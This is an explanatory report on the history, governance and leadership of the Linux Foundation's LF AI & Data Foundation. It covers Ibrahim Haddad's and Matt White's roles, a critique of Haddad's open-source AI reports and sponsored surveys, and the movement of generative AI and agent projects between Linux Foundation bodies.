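# The leadership of the LF AI &amp; Data Foundation under Ibrahim Haddad and Matt White

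## What is the LF AI &amp; Data Foundation, and who has led it?

The LF AI & Data Foundation is the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts open-source projects in artificial intelligence and data. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit founded in 2000, supports widely shared software such as the Linux operating system and groups much of that work into smaller foundations by field. LF AI & Data began in March 2018 as the LF Deep Learning Foundation and took its current name in October 2020.

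Ibrahim Haddad ran the LF AI & Data Foundation as executive director, the paid head of its staff, from early 2019 until at least July 2024. Mark Collier has held the post since 2025. Matt White directed the foundation's generative AI group and became the Linux Foundation's general manager of AI, but no source found for this report names him as executive director of LF AI & Data.

### What an umbrella foundation does for a project

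An umbrella foundation is a non-profit body that hosts many separate open-source projects and gives them shared legal, financial and administrative services. A large part of the appeal is that no contributor owns a hosted project's name. When one company does own the name, its competitors have good reason to keep their engineers away, since the owner could later turn the project to its own ends. Horovod, for example, is software that spreads the training of a neural network across many graphics processors. Uber started it and gave it to the foundation in December 2018, by which time Amazon, IBM, Intel and NVIDIA were also contributing, according to the Linux Foundation's *LF Deep Learning Welcomes Horovod Distributed Training Framework as Newest Project* (2018). *The LF Deep Learning Foundation Charter* (2018), the Linux Foundation's founding rules for the body, requires a project's trademarks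 to pass to LF Projects, LLC, which holds such marks for Linux Foundation projects.

Haddad described the other services in a talk at an IBM event on 16 July. LF AI & Data's write-up doesn't give the year, but the upcoming conferences it mentions date the talk to 2024. Hosted projects could get help with legal matters, marketing and programme management. The foundation also ran a conference series called AI_dev, offered 15 training courses, and maintained the Community Data License Agreements, which are standard contracts for sharing data, similar to open-source licences for code. At the time, it hosted 68 projects, classed by maturity as sandbox, incubation or graduated.

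Under the charter, the Linux Foundation takes 9% of the first $1 million that LF AI & Data receives in a year and 6% of anything above that, to cover finance, accounting and operations. On receipts of $3 million, the fee would be $210,000. Each project runs its own technical side, with its own charter and maintainers who decide what goes into the code.

An OSI-approved licence is a software licence that the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, accepts as meeting its definition of open source. Horovod's licence, Apache 2.0, is one, and it lets anyone use, change and sell the code for any purpose.

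An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download. Parameters are the numbers that training produces. The model's developer may still keep the training data and code private, and the licence may restrict what people do with the model.

### From LF Deep Learning to LF AI & Data

Ten companies founded the LF Deep Learning Foundation on 26 March 2018, and the Linux Foundation (2018) announced the launch at a networking conference. Seven of the companies ran telephone networks or supplied the firms that did: AT&T, Nokia, Huawei, ZTE, Amdocs, Tech Mahindra and B.Yond. The other three were Baidu, Tencent and Univa, a maker of software for computing clusters. The new foundation's first project was Acumos, a platform for building, finding and sharing AI models. AT&T and Tech Mahindra supplied its initial code. Baidu and Tencent said they would contribute EDL and Angel, respectively,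 both tools for training models across many machines.

Ciena, DiDi, Intel, Orange and Red Hat joined the foundation in August 2018, and Mazin Gilbert of AT&T became chair of its governing board that month (Linux Foundation, *LF Deep Learning Foundation Advances Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). By February 2019 the foundation had five projects: Acumos, Angel, EDL, Horovod and Pyro, a framework for probabilistic programming.

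"Deep learning", the training of many-layered neural networks, soon seemed too narrow a label. On 22 May the LF AI Foundation (2019) announced its new name and a wider scope that included machine learning and AI generally. It pointed to its "landscape", a map of the open-source AI projects it tracked across the field, which had grown from 80 to more than 170 projects in six months. The foundation hosted only a handful of them.

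The second change of name came from a merger. ODPi was a five-year-old non-profit that worked on standards for big data, especially around Hadoop, a system for storing and processing very large datasets on clusters of machines. On 26 October 2020 it joined LF AI to form LF AI & Data, according to the Linux Foundation's *New AI & Data Foundation Combines Industry's Fastest-Growing Open Source Developments* (2020). ODPi brought two projects, Egeria and OpenDS4All, to LF AI's 20. Haddad argued that AI and data tools would work together better under one roof, and that members would pay less to support them. (The same release counts nine founding members in 2018, one fewer than the launch announcement had listed.)

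Haddad also said then that LF AI had been growing by about one project a month. The foundation kept up that pace, going from 22 projects in October 2020 to 68 in July 2024, a net gain of 46 in 45 months. These are the foundation's own totals, and a count of hosted projects is weak evidence of how many people use them. The foundation is still adding projects. In late August 2026, the Linux Foundation announced that LF AI & Data had taken in AIRSEAI, a project for embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through robots and other physical machines.

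### What an executive director can and cannot decide

Companies hold most of the formal power through membership. Under the Linux Foundation's 2018 charter, every premier member, the top tier, appoints one person to the governing board. General members elect one representative for every ten of them, up to three, and the technical advisory council sends its chair. General members and the council therefore have at most four votes between them, so five premier members can outvote them. When Ericsson joined as a premier member in February 2019, it gained seats on the board, the technical council and the outreach committee (Linux Foundation, 2019). The election rules the board approved on 6 August 2024 still favor premier members, since only people from those members may stand for chair or treasurer (LF AI & Data, 2024).

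The board approves the annual budget, elects its officers, adopts policies and has to agree to each new project. Most decisions need a simple majority.

The technical advisory council has one seat for each premier member and one for each project that has won full standing on the council. To win that standing, a project needs the consent of its own technical leaders, a two-thirds vote of the council and the approval of the board. The council coordinates work between projects, recommends where money should go and writes the rules for advancing or retiring projects. According to LF AI & Data, it also sets the technical vision, approves new projects and archives old ones.

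The Linux Foundation, the parent organization, sits above both bodies. It holds the money and has "final authority" over its use. It must also approve any amendment to the charter, even one that two thirds of the board supports.

That document does not mention an executive director. On paper, the board's chair, a volunteer from a member company, manages day-to-day operational decisions. The closest thing to a job description comes from a sister body, the PyTorch Foundation, which looks after the machine-learning framework PyTorch. When White handed over as executive director there, the PyTorch Foundation (2026) published his list of his successor's duties: committees, events, community programmes, staff, finances and member recruitment, all "in partnership with the Governing Board".

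LF AI & Data probably works in much the same way, since one man now holds both posts. If so, its director can choose which companies to approach, which projects to invite, what the staff works on and what the foundation says in public. Admitting a project, passing a budget or changing the charter is not up to the director alone, and the director cannot tell a project's maintainers what to build. Amendments since 2018 may have changed some of these rules.

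The companies that the director answers to have also changed almost completely. In February 2019 the board consisted of Amdocs, AT&T, Baidu, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia, Tech Mahindra, Tencent and ZTE. Only Huawei and ZTE remain in LF AI & Data's *Governing Board, Elected Officers, & Staff*, where the other companies include Amazon Web Services, Databricks, IBM, Intel, NVIDIA and Red Hat. That page lists Brad Topol of IBM as chair, while LF AI & Data's *Governing Board* lists Zhipeng Huang of Huawei. Neither page is dated. Both include a Databricks representative who joined that company in July 2025, so both are fairly recent, but it is unclear which chair came first. Chip makers and software firms have largely replaced the telephone companies, and some of the foundation's change of direction since 2019 may be due more to that turnover than to who ran the staff.

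### Who held which office, and when

The two foundations are separate bodies with overlapping leaders, and much of the confusion about who led what comes from there.

| Office | Holder | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive director, LF AI & Data (and its predecessors) | Ibrahim Haddad | Between 13 December 2018 and 21 February 2019 | After 16 July 2024; month not found |
| Executive director, PyTorch Foundation | Ibrahim Haddad | 12 September 2022 | By 11 June 2024 |
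| General manager of AI, Linux Foundation | Matt White | By 11 June 2024 | Not found |
| Executive director, PyTorch Foundation | Matt White | June 2024 | 11 February 2026 |
| General manager of AI and infrastructure, Linux Foundation | Mark Collier | 2025; month not found | Current |
| Executive director, LF AI & Data | Mark Collier | 2025; month not found | Current |
| Executive director, PyTorch Foundation | Mark Collier | 11 February 2026 | Current |
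| Chief technology officer, PyTorch Foundation, and global chief technology officer of AI, Linux Foundation | Matt White | 11 February 2026 | Current |

Two press releases show that Haddad became executive director of LF Deep Learning between 13 December 2018 and 21 February 2019. In the first, he welcomed Horovod as the Linux Foundation's director of research. In the second, he welcomed Ericsson as executive director of LF Deep Learning. The sources found for this report don't name anyone who held that post before him.

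Haddad has a doctorate in computer science from Concordia University in Montreal and worked at Ericsson Research, Open Source Development Labs, Motorola, Palm and Hewlett-Packard. Before his last spell at the Linux Foundation, he was vice president of research and development at Samsung Research in Silicon Valley.

In September 2022 Meta gave up control of PyTorch, which its researchers had led, and the Linux Foundation set up the PyTorch Foundation to take it over. The Linux Foundation chose Haddad, already its vice president of strategic programmes, as the new foundation's first executive director, according to a press release published by Datanami as *Meta Transitions PyTorch to the Linux Foundation* (2022). He kept his existing post. UXL Foundation's *Dr. Ibrahim Haddad AI 2023* (2023) describes him as leading both LF AI & Data and the PyTorch Foundation in July 2023.

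Haddad gave up the two jobs at different times. White had taken over at the PyTorch Foundation by 11 June 2024, but Haddad was still speaking as executive director of LF AI & Data five weeks later. OpenForum Europe's *Dr. Ibrahim Haddad*, an undated speaker biography, lists him as head of infotainment at Volvo Cars but does not give the month he moved. The sources found do not show when he left LF AI & Data or who ran it between his departure and Collier's arrival.

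White may have filled in as executive director for a time after Haddad left, but nothing found confirms that or rules it out. He had directed the Generative AI Commons, LF AI & Data's open-membership group for generative AI, and he was general manager of AI across the Linux Foundation when the PyTorch Foundation (2024) announced his appointment. But Haddad was still executive director of LF AI & Data that July, so the general manager's post did not include the directorship, at least at first. Titles don't reliably show who led the foundation, since one LF AI & Data biography calls Haddad its "General Manager".

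White had worked in AI, data, autonomous systems and simulation for more than 25 years before taking these posts, including on large AI deployments for telecoms, gaming and media companies. He also co-founded and chaired the Open Metaverse Foundation, another Linux Foundation body.

Collier co-founded OpenStack, open-source software for running cloud data centres, in 2010, and spent 13 years building the foundation around it, now the OpenInfra Foundation. That foundation merged with the Linux Foundation in 2025. Collier later wrote on the PyTorch Foundation's blog that he became general manager of AI and infrastructure and executive director of LF AI & Data that year. He gave no month, but he was already listed as general manager of AI and infrastructure in the Sched speaker list for the 2025 AI_dev Europe conference. It is unclear from the sources found whether White gave up the title of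 general manager at that point or kept it alongside Collier for a while.

On 11 February 2026 White announced that he was becoming chief technology officer of the PyTorch Foundation and global chief technology officer of AI at the Linux Foundation, with immediate effect. Collier took over as the PyTorch Foundation's executive director the same day. White said the roles were split because the organisation had grown and he did not want its pace to depend on one leader's time. He kept technical strategy and work with the technical council, and Collier took on operations and the business side.

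That arrangement still appears to be in place. Collier opened the PyTorch conference in San Jose in October as executive director, according to the PyTorch Foundation's *PyTorch Conference North America 2026* (2026). On an undated staff page, the PyTorch Foundation lists White as chief technology officer of the PyTorch Foundation and of "AgenticAI" (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) at the Linux Foundation. That may be a new role or a looser description of the one he announced in February. At LF AI & Data, Collier heads a listed staff of four that includes John Mertic, who was director of ODPi when it merged into the foundation in 2020.

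## What did Haddad's ebooks and reports find?

Haddad wrote two studies of open-source AI for the Linux Foundation, an ebook in 2018 and a report in 2022. In both, he broadly concluded that AI projects do better when many organisations contribute and a neutral body hosts them. The 2022 report is useful as a count of the field's projects, but it gives little evidence that neutral hosting helps, and Haddad's employer stood to gain if readers accepted the argument.

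### The 2018 ebook

The Linux Foundation published Haddad's ebook *Open Source AI: Projects, Insights, and Trends* in May 2018, two months after launching LF Deep Learning, which Haddad did not yet run. Haddad examined 16 popular projects in more than 100 pages, including TensorFlow, Caffe, Apache Spark and Acumos, according to the Linux Foundation's *Free Ebook Offers Insight on 16 Open Source AI Projects* (2018). He covered each project's history, code and developers' contributions on the code-hosting site GitHub.

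Andrew Bringaze, a developer at the Linux Foundation, summarized the ebook's three conclusions (Bringaze, in *Open Source AI*). The first was that "incubators work". Several projects had benefited dramatically from joining an organization that supports young projects. The second was that projects with a wider mix of contributors lasted longer and were more likely to survive when a major contributor changed strategy. The third was that the field was consolidating, with some projects stopping, or looking likely to, as their contributors moved to competing ones.

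The point about contributors is plausible. If one company writes nearly all of a project's code and then loses interest, few people are left who know how the code works. But 16 well-known projects are a poor test. Companies are drawn to projects that are already doing well, so a wide mix of contributors may be a result of success as much as a cause. Incubators can also pick promising projects that might have grown anyway.

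### The 316 projects

By March 2022, Haddad had been executive director for about three years and could draw on the foundation's landscape map, which had nearly doubled in size since May 2019. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data in Open Source*, Haddad (2022) counted 316 projects, with more than 500 million lines of code and more than 35,000 active developers. 102 companies had founded many of the projects, and 12 universities and research institutes had founded others.

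| Projects on the landscape, February 2022 | Number | Share of 316 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted by LF AI & Data | 36 | 11.4% |
| Apache 2.0 licence | 207 | 65.5% |
| MIT licence | 52 | 16.5% |
| BSD 3-Clause licence | 29 | 9.2% |
| Started in the United States | 251 | 79.4% |
| Started in China | 19 | 6.0% |
| Started in Germany | 9 | 2.8% |

The three licences in the table cover 91% of the projects. All three let a company sell products that include the code without publishing its own changes to the code. Google, Microsoft and Meta had founded 48 of the projects between them.

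The American share measures where projects began, and their developers may live anywhere. It may be too high because people add projects to the landscape through GitHub, which would make it easier to miss Chinese projects that keep their code on Chinese sites.

### From consumer to leader

Haddad also described four stages that companies go through with open source. A consumer builds open-source code into its own products, usually because its engineers like the code. A participant joins discussions and events, and encourages its developers to work on the projects it depends on. A contributor supplies more code and starts projects of its own. A leader has earned enough trust from other developers to help steer the projects that matter most to its business.

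Engineers usually drive the early stages, and senior managers take an interest once the work has started to produce results. Some companies remain consumers because that is all they need. Haddad did not count how many companies had reached each stage, so the path is better read as advice than as a finding.

Haddad thought many of the field's problems began inside companies. A company would release a tool it had built for its own product, and other companies would turn out to have released tools for the same job. Deep learning had many of these overlapping projects, all competing for the same developers and users. Companies also concentrated on their own projects and contributed "little if anything" to anyone else's, so few of the tools connected well with each other.

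Founders also often kept too much control. Some projects had no formal rules, and the founders made every decision. Others had poorly documented rules, or rules that guaranteed the founders a majority vote. Some founders developed code in private and published it only occasionally. They could treat outsiders' code as second-class however good it was, and outsiders tend to leave when founders ignore them. Haddad called a lack of varied contributors "an existential risk for most projects".

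A growing project also needs someone to run its website, pay for testing, manage its trademark and check its licences. Haddad recommended a neutral host such as LF AI & Data for all of these problems. One page of the report lists the foundation's services and gives an email address for projects that want to join.

He expected overlapping projects to consolidate into fewer ones. He thought this would benefit nearly everyone, since developers would take their skills to the newer projects.

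### Does the evidence support neutral hosting?

The report has no comparison group. Haddad left the foundation's own projects out of his discussion of governance problems, reasoning that they have to publish their rules, but published rules don't stop one company from writing most of a project's code. He also did not say how many of the other 280 projects had each problem, or whether hosted projects had gained more contributors than similar projects elsewhere.

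His main evidence for hosting was the foundation's graduated, or most mature, projects. Many had joined with only a couple of organisations contributing, he wrote, and had grown to hundreds of developers from dozens of organisations. But the foundation graduates a project only when it already has a steady flow of code from a range of organisations. Any group of projects chosen that way will have a wide mix of contributors, whether or not hosting helped. The report's chart shows just five graduated projects, next to 22 in incubation and five in the sandbox. (Those add up to 32, not 36.)

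Haddad also acknowledged that a single large company heavily influenced some of the most popular projects, and that projects benefit from the momentum such a company provides. Those projects became popular despite a founder's control, though such control may well put off outside developers.

The growth figures are also hard to interpret, because Haddad did not separate growth within projects from growth due to new projects joining. He reported that total commits, or recorded changes to the code, had risen by 199% across the hosted projects in about three years, and that the number of contributors had risen by 190%, to 15,118. The foundation had five projects in February 2019 and 36 three years later.

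Contributor counts also vary widely by source. In spring 2025 the foundation claimed 100,000 contributors across 67 projects on its home page, *Open Source Innovation in Artificial Intelligence and Data*. The Linux Foundation's undated dashboard, *LF AI & Data*, lists 54,480 contributors across 72 projects.

The foundation compiled the list of 316 projects itself, and Haddad gave no criteria for deciding which projects were important enough to include. This most affects the claim that the foundation hosted 11% of the field's key projects. If there were 600 comparable projects, its share would be 6%.

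Haddad gave one condition for a listing, an OSI-approved licence, but his chart includes a project under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use, a restriction the OSI's definition rules out. One project in 316 barely changes the shares, but its inclusion suggests that nobody checked every entry.

The licence condition causes a bigger problem for Haddad's conclusion that "no successful projects use custom open source licenses". A list meant to leave out projects with unapproved licences can't show whether such projects succeed.

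Haddad also seems to have used the 316 projects to illustrate a view he already held. In 2018, when the ebook came out, he said that where talent is expensive "the network effects of open source are very strong", and he repeated the sentence in 2022. The ebook already contained two of the later report's main conclusions, that incubation works and that projects will consolidate.

The report still has merit. It gave companies and researchers an early public inventory of a field that was hard to see as a whole, and anyone could propose corrections to the landscape on GitHub. The licence and country charts both add up to 316. Haddad's description of founder control also fits Meta's decision six months later to hand PyTorch to a new foundation. That decision shows that one very large founder saw value in a neutral home, but not that the move brought in more contributors.

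LF AI & Data released the text as "an editorial", while the Linux Foundation's *AI is better with open source* (2022) presented it as a paper from Linux Foundation Research, the parent body's research group. "Editorial" is the better description, because the text argues for a particular way of running projects, though it also includes a useful inventory.

Haddad ended by declaring that open source had "already won in AI and data", a line Irving Wladawsky-Berger repeated on his technology blog that year. But Haddad counted only open-source projects, and without figures for the use of proprietary systems, there is no way to tell whether open source was ahead.

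The report's 11 categories also did not include generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code. They covered machine learning, deep learning, reinforcement learning, programming, data, models, trusted AI, distributed computing, security, natural language processing and notebook software. The omission is understandable for early 2022, although large language models were already prominent. Wladawsky-Berger discussed both GPT-3 and Haddad's report in the same post.

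### The surveys of 2023 and 2024

Linux Foundation Research published a survey on open-source generative AI in December 2023, while Haddad was still executive director, but he was not one of its authors. The Japanese edition, *2023年 オープンソースの生成 AI に関する調査レポート*, lists the authors as Adrienn Lawson, Marco Gerosa, Stephen Hendrick, Matt White and Lucy Hyde. White directed the foundation's Generative AI Commons. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, wrote the foreword.

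The companies surveyed thought open-source generative AI was better than proprietary systems for collaboration, innovation and ease of integration. They rated the two about equally for accuracy and scalability. Nearly all said neutrality was important in governing generative AI.

These are opinions about the technology, and the researchers did not test any systems. The answer on neutrality is also weak support for a neutral foundation. Few people would say they want biased governance, and a respondent could value neutrality but prefer to get it from a regulator or standards body.

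LF AI & Data promoted the 2024 study on its home page, next to invitations to join the foundation and to host projects there. The foundation highlighted that 84% of organisations had moderate to high adoption of generative AI and that 41% were "using open-source infrastructure". The second figure seems to conflict with another Linux Foundation report, which Meta advertised a year later with the claim that nearly nine in ten organisations adopting AI used some open-source technology in their AI infrastructure. The 41% may describe how much of an organisation's infrastructure is open source, which would remove most of the conflict.

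Adoption figures vary just as widely. In *The Value of Open Source AI for the Canadian Economy*, Carter and Hermansen (2026) cite a 2024 Linux Foundation study, probably the same one, as finding that up to 94% of companies had adopted AI in some form. They also cite a figure showing that 34% of organisations worldwide had implemented AI. Much of the gap must come from differing definitions, since adoption "in some form" includes trying a chatbot in one department.

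The results probably also depend on who answers the surveys. Linux Foundation Research invites people to join a forum, take its surveys and earn discounts on events and training. People who want those discounts are likely to be more involved with open source than the average employee, so the percentages better reflect the views of people close to open source than those of companies in general.

### Who pays for the research?

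The Linux Foundation, the parent of LF AI & Data, sells sponsorship of its studies. Its *LF Research Sponsorship Prospectus*, from October 2024, offers sponsors "brand visibility", "thought leadership" and early access to findings. It also promises research that will "establish independent facts". In another description of its services, the Linux Foundation tells projects that findings will give their marketing teams material to use.

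Partners sometimes write the reports too. LF AI & Data was one of five partners in the Linux Foundation's *Enterprise Transitions to the Agentic Era* (2026), a study of how companies are adopting AI agents. Two of its three authors worked for other partners, Guru Technologies and Futurewei. The study's main conclusion was that trust, governance and cost hold companies back more than the models' abilities do.

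None of this makes the findings false, and outsiders can recalculate the figures because the research group has published more than 50 studies under Creative Commons licences and released datasets under an open data licence. Sponsored work can also produce awkward results. *Red Hat Funded a Report That Estimates 25% of PRs Are AI Slop* (Rudra, 2026) describes a Red Hat-funded survey on generative AI in open-source development, which the research group published in October 2026. The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* reported that AI had cut coding time in half, but respondents considered a quarter of the code changes that outsiders proposed to be "AI slop", or poor-quality AI output. Only 35% of projects had a formal policy allowing AI contributions.

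Meta's sponsorship is harder to set aside, because Meta makes Llama, a family of open-weight models. Meta commissioned a 2025 Linux Foundation report on the economic effects of open-source AI, according to Nagle's *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (2025). It then used the report in *New research*, a paid message on the news site Axios that also promoted Llama and its 1.2 billion downloads. In February 2026, the Linux Foundation and Meta released a similar report on India, which found that 76% of Indian startups use open-source AI (Linux Foundation, 2026).

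Meta also commissioned Carter and Hermansen's report on Canada, which came out the same month. Meta's *AI Forecast to Power a Decade of Economic and Job Growth* (2026) calls it "independent research". Carter and Hermansen, both of the Linux Foundation, reviewed existing studies from industry, universities and open-source groups. According to their summary, AI could add up to 9% to Canada's GDP by 2035 and $180 billion a year by 2030. Generative AI could raise workers' productivity by 8% and create more than 35,000 jobs within five years.

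Despite the report's title, those figures cover both proprietary and open-source AI, so they can't show how much Canada would gain by choosing open models. Carter and Hermansen make a more relevant claim, that organisations using open-source models save more money and get products to market faster than those relying only on proprietary ones. They cite the Linux Foundation's 2025 report, which Meta had also commissioned.

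## How did the foundation turn to generative AI?

LF AI & Data set up a group for generative AI in September 2023 and then took in several projects for building and running large language models. Two of the best known, vLLM and DeepSpeed, moved to the PyTorch Foundation in May 2025, and the most widely used agent projects went to a third body, the Agentic AI Foundation. Interest in generative AI was rising across the field by 2023, which probably explains the timing. Most of the projects that arrived did so because of member companies. White's influence is clearest in the foundation's work on openness and in the expansion of the PyTorch Foundation.

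### The Generative AI Commons

On 21 September 2023 LF AI & Data launched the Generative AI Commons. The foundation reported over 55 projects, over 60 members and over 27,000 active contributors at the time. The Commons had five areas of work:

- hosting language models that it considered trustworthy
- tools for training and running models
- open datasets
- a way to evaluate how open a project is
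- AI governance and education

The fourth of these became the Model Openness Framework.

The group's first technical project was RWKV, a family of language models that began in the EleutherAI community under Bo Peng. Stability AI sponsored the computing power for the original models. Most language models are transformers, which process all the earlier text to produce each new word, so they need more memory as the text gets longer. A recurrent neural network carries forward a summary of fixed size, which makes it efficient to run but slow to train. RWKV trains in parallel like a transformer and runs like a recurrent network. LF AI & Data said in a later post that RWKV's Eagle 7B model beat every other openly available model on multilingual benchmarks, but gave no scores.

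White, the director of the Commons, presented it at a Linux Foundation conference that December. VentureBeat reported that the Commons had more than 100 active members and four workstreams: models and data, frameworks, applications, and education. White said the foundation would host more generative AI projects, "whether they be models, datasets, or applications". Most of the projects that followed were software for running models or building products on them.

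Early in 2024, at the Commons' request, the foundation turned its older Trusted AI Committee into a fifth workstream, Responsible AI, according to LF AI & Data's timeline. In August the Commons merged its models and data workstream with applications, which brought the number back to four. The merged group was to map the field, find projects the foundation might host, and get model developers and users involved (LF AI & Data, 2024).

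According to an LF AI & Data announcement, Anni Lai of Futurewei, Huawei's American research arm, became chair of the Commons in 2024, with Alexy Khrabrov of IBM as vice chair. Arnaud Le Hors, also of IBM, later replaced Khrabrov.

### Safety, enterprise software and vLLM

In February 2024 LF AI & Data joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 200 organisations led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The consortium's task was to develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI systems and making them safer. Members of the Commons joined all five of its working groups, which covered risk management, synthetic data, capability evaluations, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and safety and security. White, Malaika and colleagues hoped the Commons' publications would help the consortium, but they named no guideline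 that Commons members had shaped. Membership shows little beyond the foundation's wish to take part in safety policy.

The Open Platform for Enterprise AI (OPEA) followed on 16 April 2024. It deals mainly with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a company's documents and gives the relevant passages to a language model to use in its answer. A company building such a system has to combine a model, a database, a search component and other parts, often from different suppliers. OPEA's backers wanted to standardise those parts and publish working examples. LF AI & Data (2024) named 15 backers, including Intel, Hugging Face, Red Hat, SAS, VMware and the MariaDB Foundation.

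vLLM was a bigger catch. It is software for running language models, and it began at the University of California, Berkeley. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for the text so far, and these can fill a graphics processor's memory. vLLM manages that memory more efficiently, so one machine can serve more users. LF AI & Data said it could handle up to 24 times as much work as Hugging Face's Transformers library. The vLLM team began the process of joining in July 2024. It wanted open ownership, and vLLM's announcement promised that "no one party" would have exclusive control.

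In its annual report, published in January, LF AI & Data (2025) said it had 67 projects and 75 members at the end of 2024, after adding 11 of each that year. It also claimed over 100,000 developers, almost four times the 2023 figure, though the number of projects had risen by only about a fifth. The 2023 figure covered "active" contributors, so much of the increase may come from a change in how the foundation counted.

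### Projects leave for the PyTorch Foundation

In January 2025, Microsoft contributed DeepSpeed, software that spreads the training of very large models over up to thousands of graphics processors. LF AI & Data said joining would give the project a network of contributors and more technical and operational resources. DeepSpeed stayed with the foundation for about four months.

On 7 May 2025 the PyTorch Foundation, then led by White, became an umbrella foundation and accepted vLLM and DeepSpeed as its first additional projects. Ray, which spreads AI work across many machines, joined that October. In the PyTorch Foundation's *The Next Chapter, Together* (2026), White writes that during his time as executive director the foundation grew from one hosted project to four and nearly doubled its membership to 33 organisations. Attendance at the main conference rose from about 300 to more than 3,000.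 He also launched a technical advisory council and five working groups, on subjects such as security and the use of several cloud providers.

Most of the new members probably joined before the new projects did. The PyTorch Foundation already had over 30 member companies when it announced the expansion (PyTorch Foundation, 2025). PyTorch was also a standard tool for AI research by then, so White started from a much stronger position than the head of a new foundation would.

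The project leaders gave technical reasons for the move. Simon Mo, who co-leads vLLM, said it was built on PyTorch and deeply integrated with it. Olatunji Ruwase, who leads DeepSpeed, said it had depended on PyTorch's features from the start. These reasons are believable, since a change to PyTorch can break software built on it, and sharing a foundation should make coordination easier. Neutral ownership can't explain the move, because LF AI & Data already offered it.

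White may also have been involved in moving the two projects. He was also the Linux Foundation's general manager of AI, while LF AI & Data had only an interim executive director, Todd Moore, by the end of April 2025. White presented the expansion as the next step after PyTorch's rapid growth and said the foundation would also consider software for AI agents. But the sources found do not show who first suggested the move.

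The PyTorch Foundation has kept growing since White handed over to Collier. It had added Helion and Safetensors and hosted six projects by summer 2026, according to the foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI*.

### Why did the agent projects go elsewhere?

LF AI & Data got into AI agents early. On 29 April 2025 it announced three projects from IBM. Docling turns documents into structured data, Data Prep Kit cleans data for language models, and BeeAI lets developers build agents and have them work together. BeeAI used IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), a set of rules for how agents exchange messages. AIwire's *Linux Foundation Expands AI Tooling with 3 IBM-Backed Open Source Projects* (2025) carries the full announcement.

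Google released a competing protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), that April, and more than 100 companies eventually supported it. In June Google gave it directly to the Linux Foundation rather than to LF AI & Data. In August, *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*, by Blair of IBM and Segal of Google (2025), explained that the two companies had since agreed to bring their protocols together. ACP, which LF AI & Data had hosted for about five months, joined a larger protocol outside the foundation.

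The Linux Foundation created the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025. Anthropic gave it the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to tools and data. OpenAI gave it AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block gave it goose, a framework for building agents. All three companies became platinum members, along with Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Platinum membership cost $350,000, according to Willison's blog (2025). By late February 2026, 97 more organisations had joined, bringing the total to nearly 150, about twice as many as LF AI & Data had at the end of 2024. In August 2026, the A2A protocol also moved to the Agentic AI Foundation (Axios, 2026).

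| Project | Contributor | First Linux Foundation home | Later move |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | University of California, Berkeley | LF AI & Data, July 2024 | PyTorch Foundation, May 2025 |
| DeepSpeed | Microsoft | LF AI & Data, January 2025 | PyTorch Foundation, May 2025 |
| ACP | IBM | LF AI & Data, March 2025 | Joined A2A, August 2025 |
| A2A | Google | Linux Foundation directly, June 2025 | Agentic AI Foundation, August 2026 |
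| Ray | Anyscale | PyTorch Foundation, October 2025 | None found |
| MCP | Anthropic | Agentic AI Foundation, December 2025 | None found |

The founders said they wanted neutral governance for agent software. They did not say why they didn't choose LF AI & Data, which also offers that. One likely reason is that a new foundation let Anthropic, OpenAI and Block help set its direction from the start. At LF AI & Data, they would have joined a board on which IBM, Intel and others already had seats. The new foundation also let members pay for work on agents alone. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes it as a "directed fund", meaning money the Linux Foundation holds for a particular purpose.

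None of these moves took a project out of the parent Linux Foundation. Some of the people are also the same, including Mazin Gilbert, the Agentic AI Foundation's executive director, who chaired LF Deep Learning's governing board in 2018.

LF AI & Data has continued to add projects, and more of them now involve data, documents and robots. In August 2025 it took in Vortex, a file format for fast data analysis, and in June 2026 it started a working group on DocLang, a document standard for AI systems. AIRSEAI, which joined on 26 August 2026, came from a research institute in Shenzhen. Robot makers tend to use their own incompatible software, and AIRSEAI's developers want to let researchers test and run the same AI on different machines, according to the Linux Foundation's *LF AI & Data Foundation Welcomes AIRSEAI* (2026). Overall growth seems to have slowed, though. LF AI & Data's home page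 still listed 67 projects in 2026, although that figure may have been out of date.

### Leaders, companies or the times?

The case for Haddad and White rests mostly on the Commons. As executive director, Haddad publicly backed the turn to generative AI. White directed the Commons, presented its plans and, according to LF AI & Data's minutes, was still reporting on it to the technical advisory council in March 2024. The Commons launched with a plan to evaluate openness, and White later led that work. The work did not directly promote any member's product, although companies that already release their models under permissive licences stand to gain from it. White also led the PyTorch Foundation through its expansion. There is less evidence that either man chose the particular projects that joined LF AI & Data, and Haddad had left by the time most of the agent projects appeared.

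There is stronger evidence that companies influenced the foundation's projects. In 2023, before the Commons began, Amazon Web Services, Intel and IBM became premier members with seats on the governing board. When Haddad announced IBM's new status, he wrote that IBM already had nine projects at the foundation and could now "actively shape" its direction. IBM staff have since served as vice chairs of the Commons and as chair of the technical advisory council, which helps decide which projects join.

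OPEA is the best example. Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, had announced plans for an open enterprise AI platform at an Intel event before the foundation launched it. Intel (2024) then promised example systems that would run on its own Xeon and Gaudi chips. Microsoft became a premier member in the first half of 2024 and contributed DeepSpeed in January 2025. Even vLLM, a university project, had maintainers from four premier members: Amazon Web Services, Databricks, IBM and Neural Magic. RWKV is an exception, since it came from a volunteer community.

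Company influence can also explain why projects went elsewhere. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft were premier members of LF AI & Data, but both paid for the top tier of the Agentic AI Foundation. IBM, which had contributed its own agent project to LF AI & Data, joined that foundation only at the second tier.

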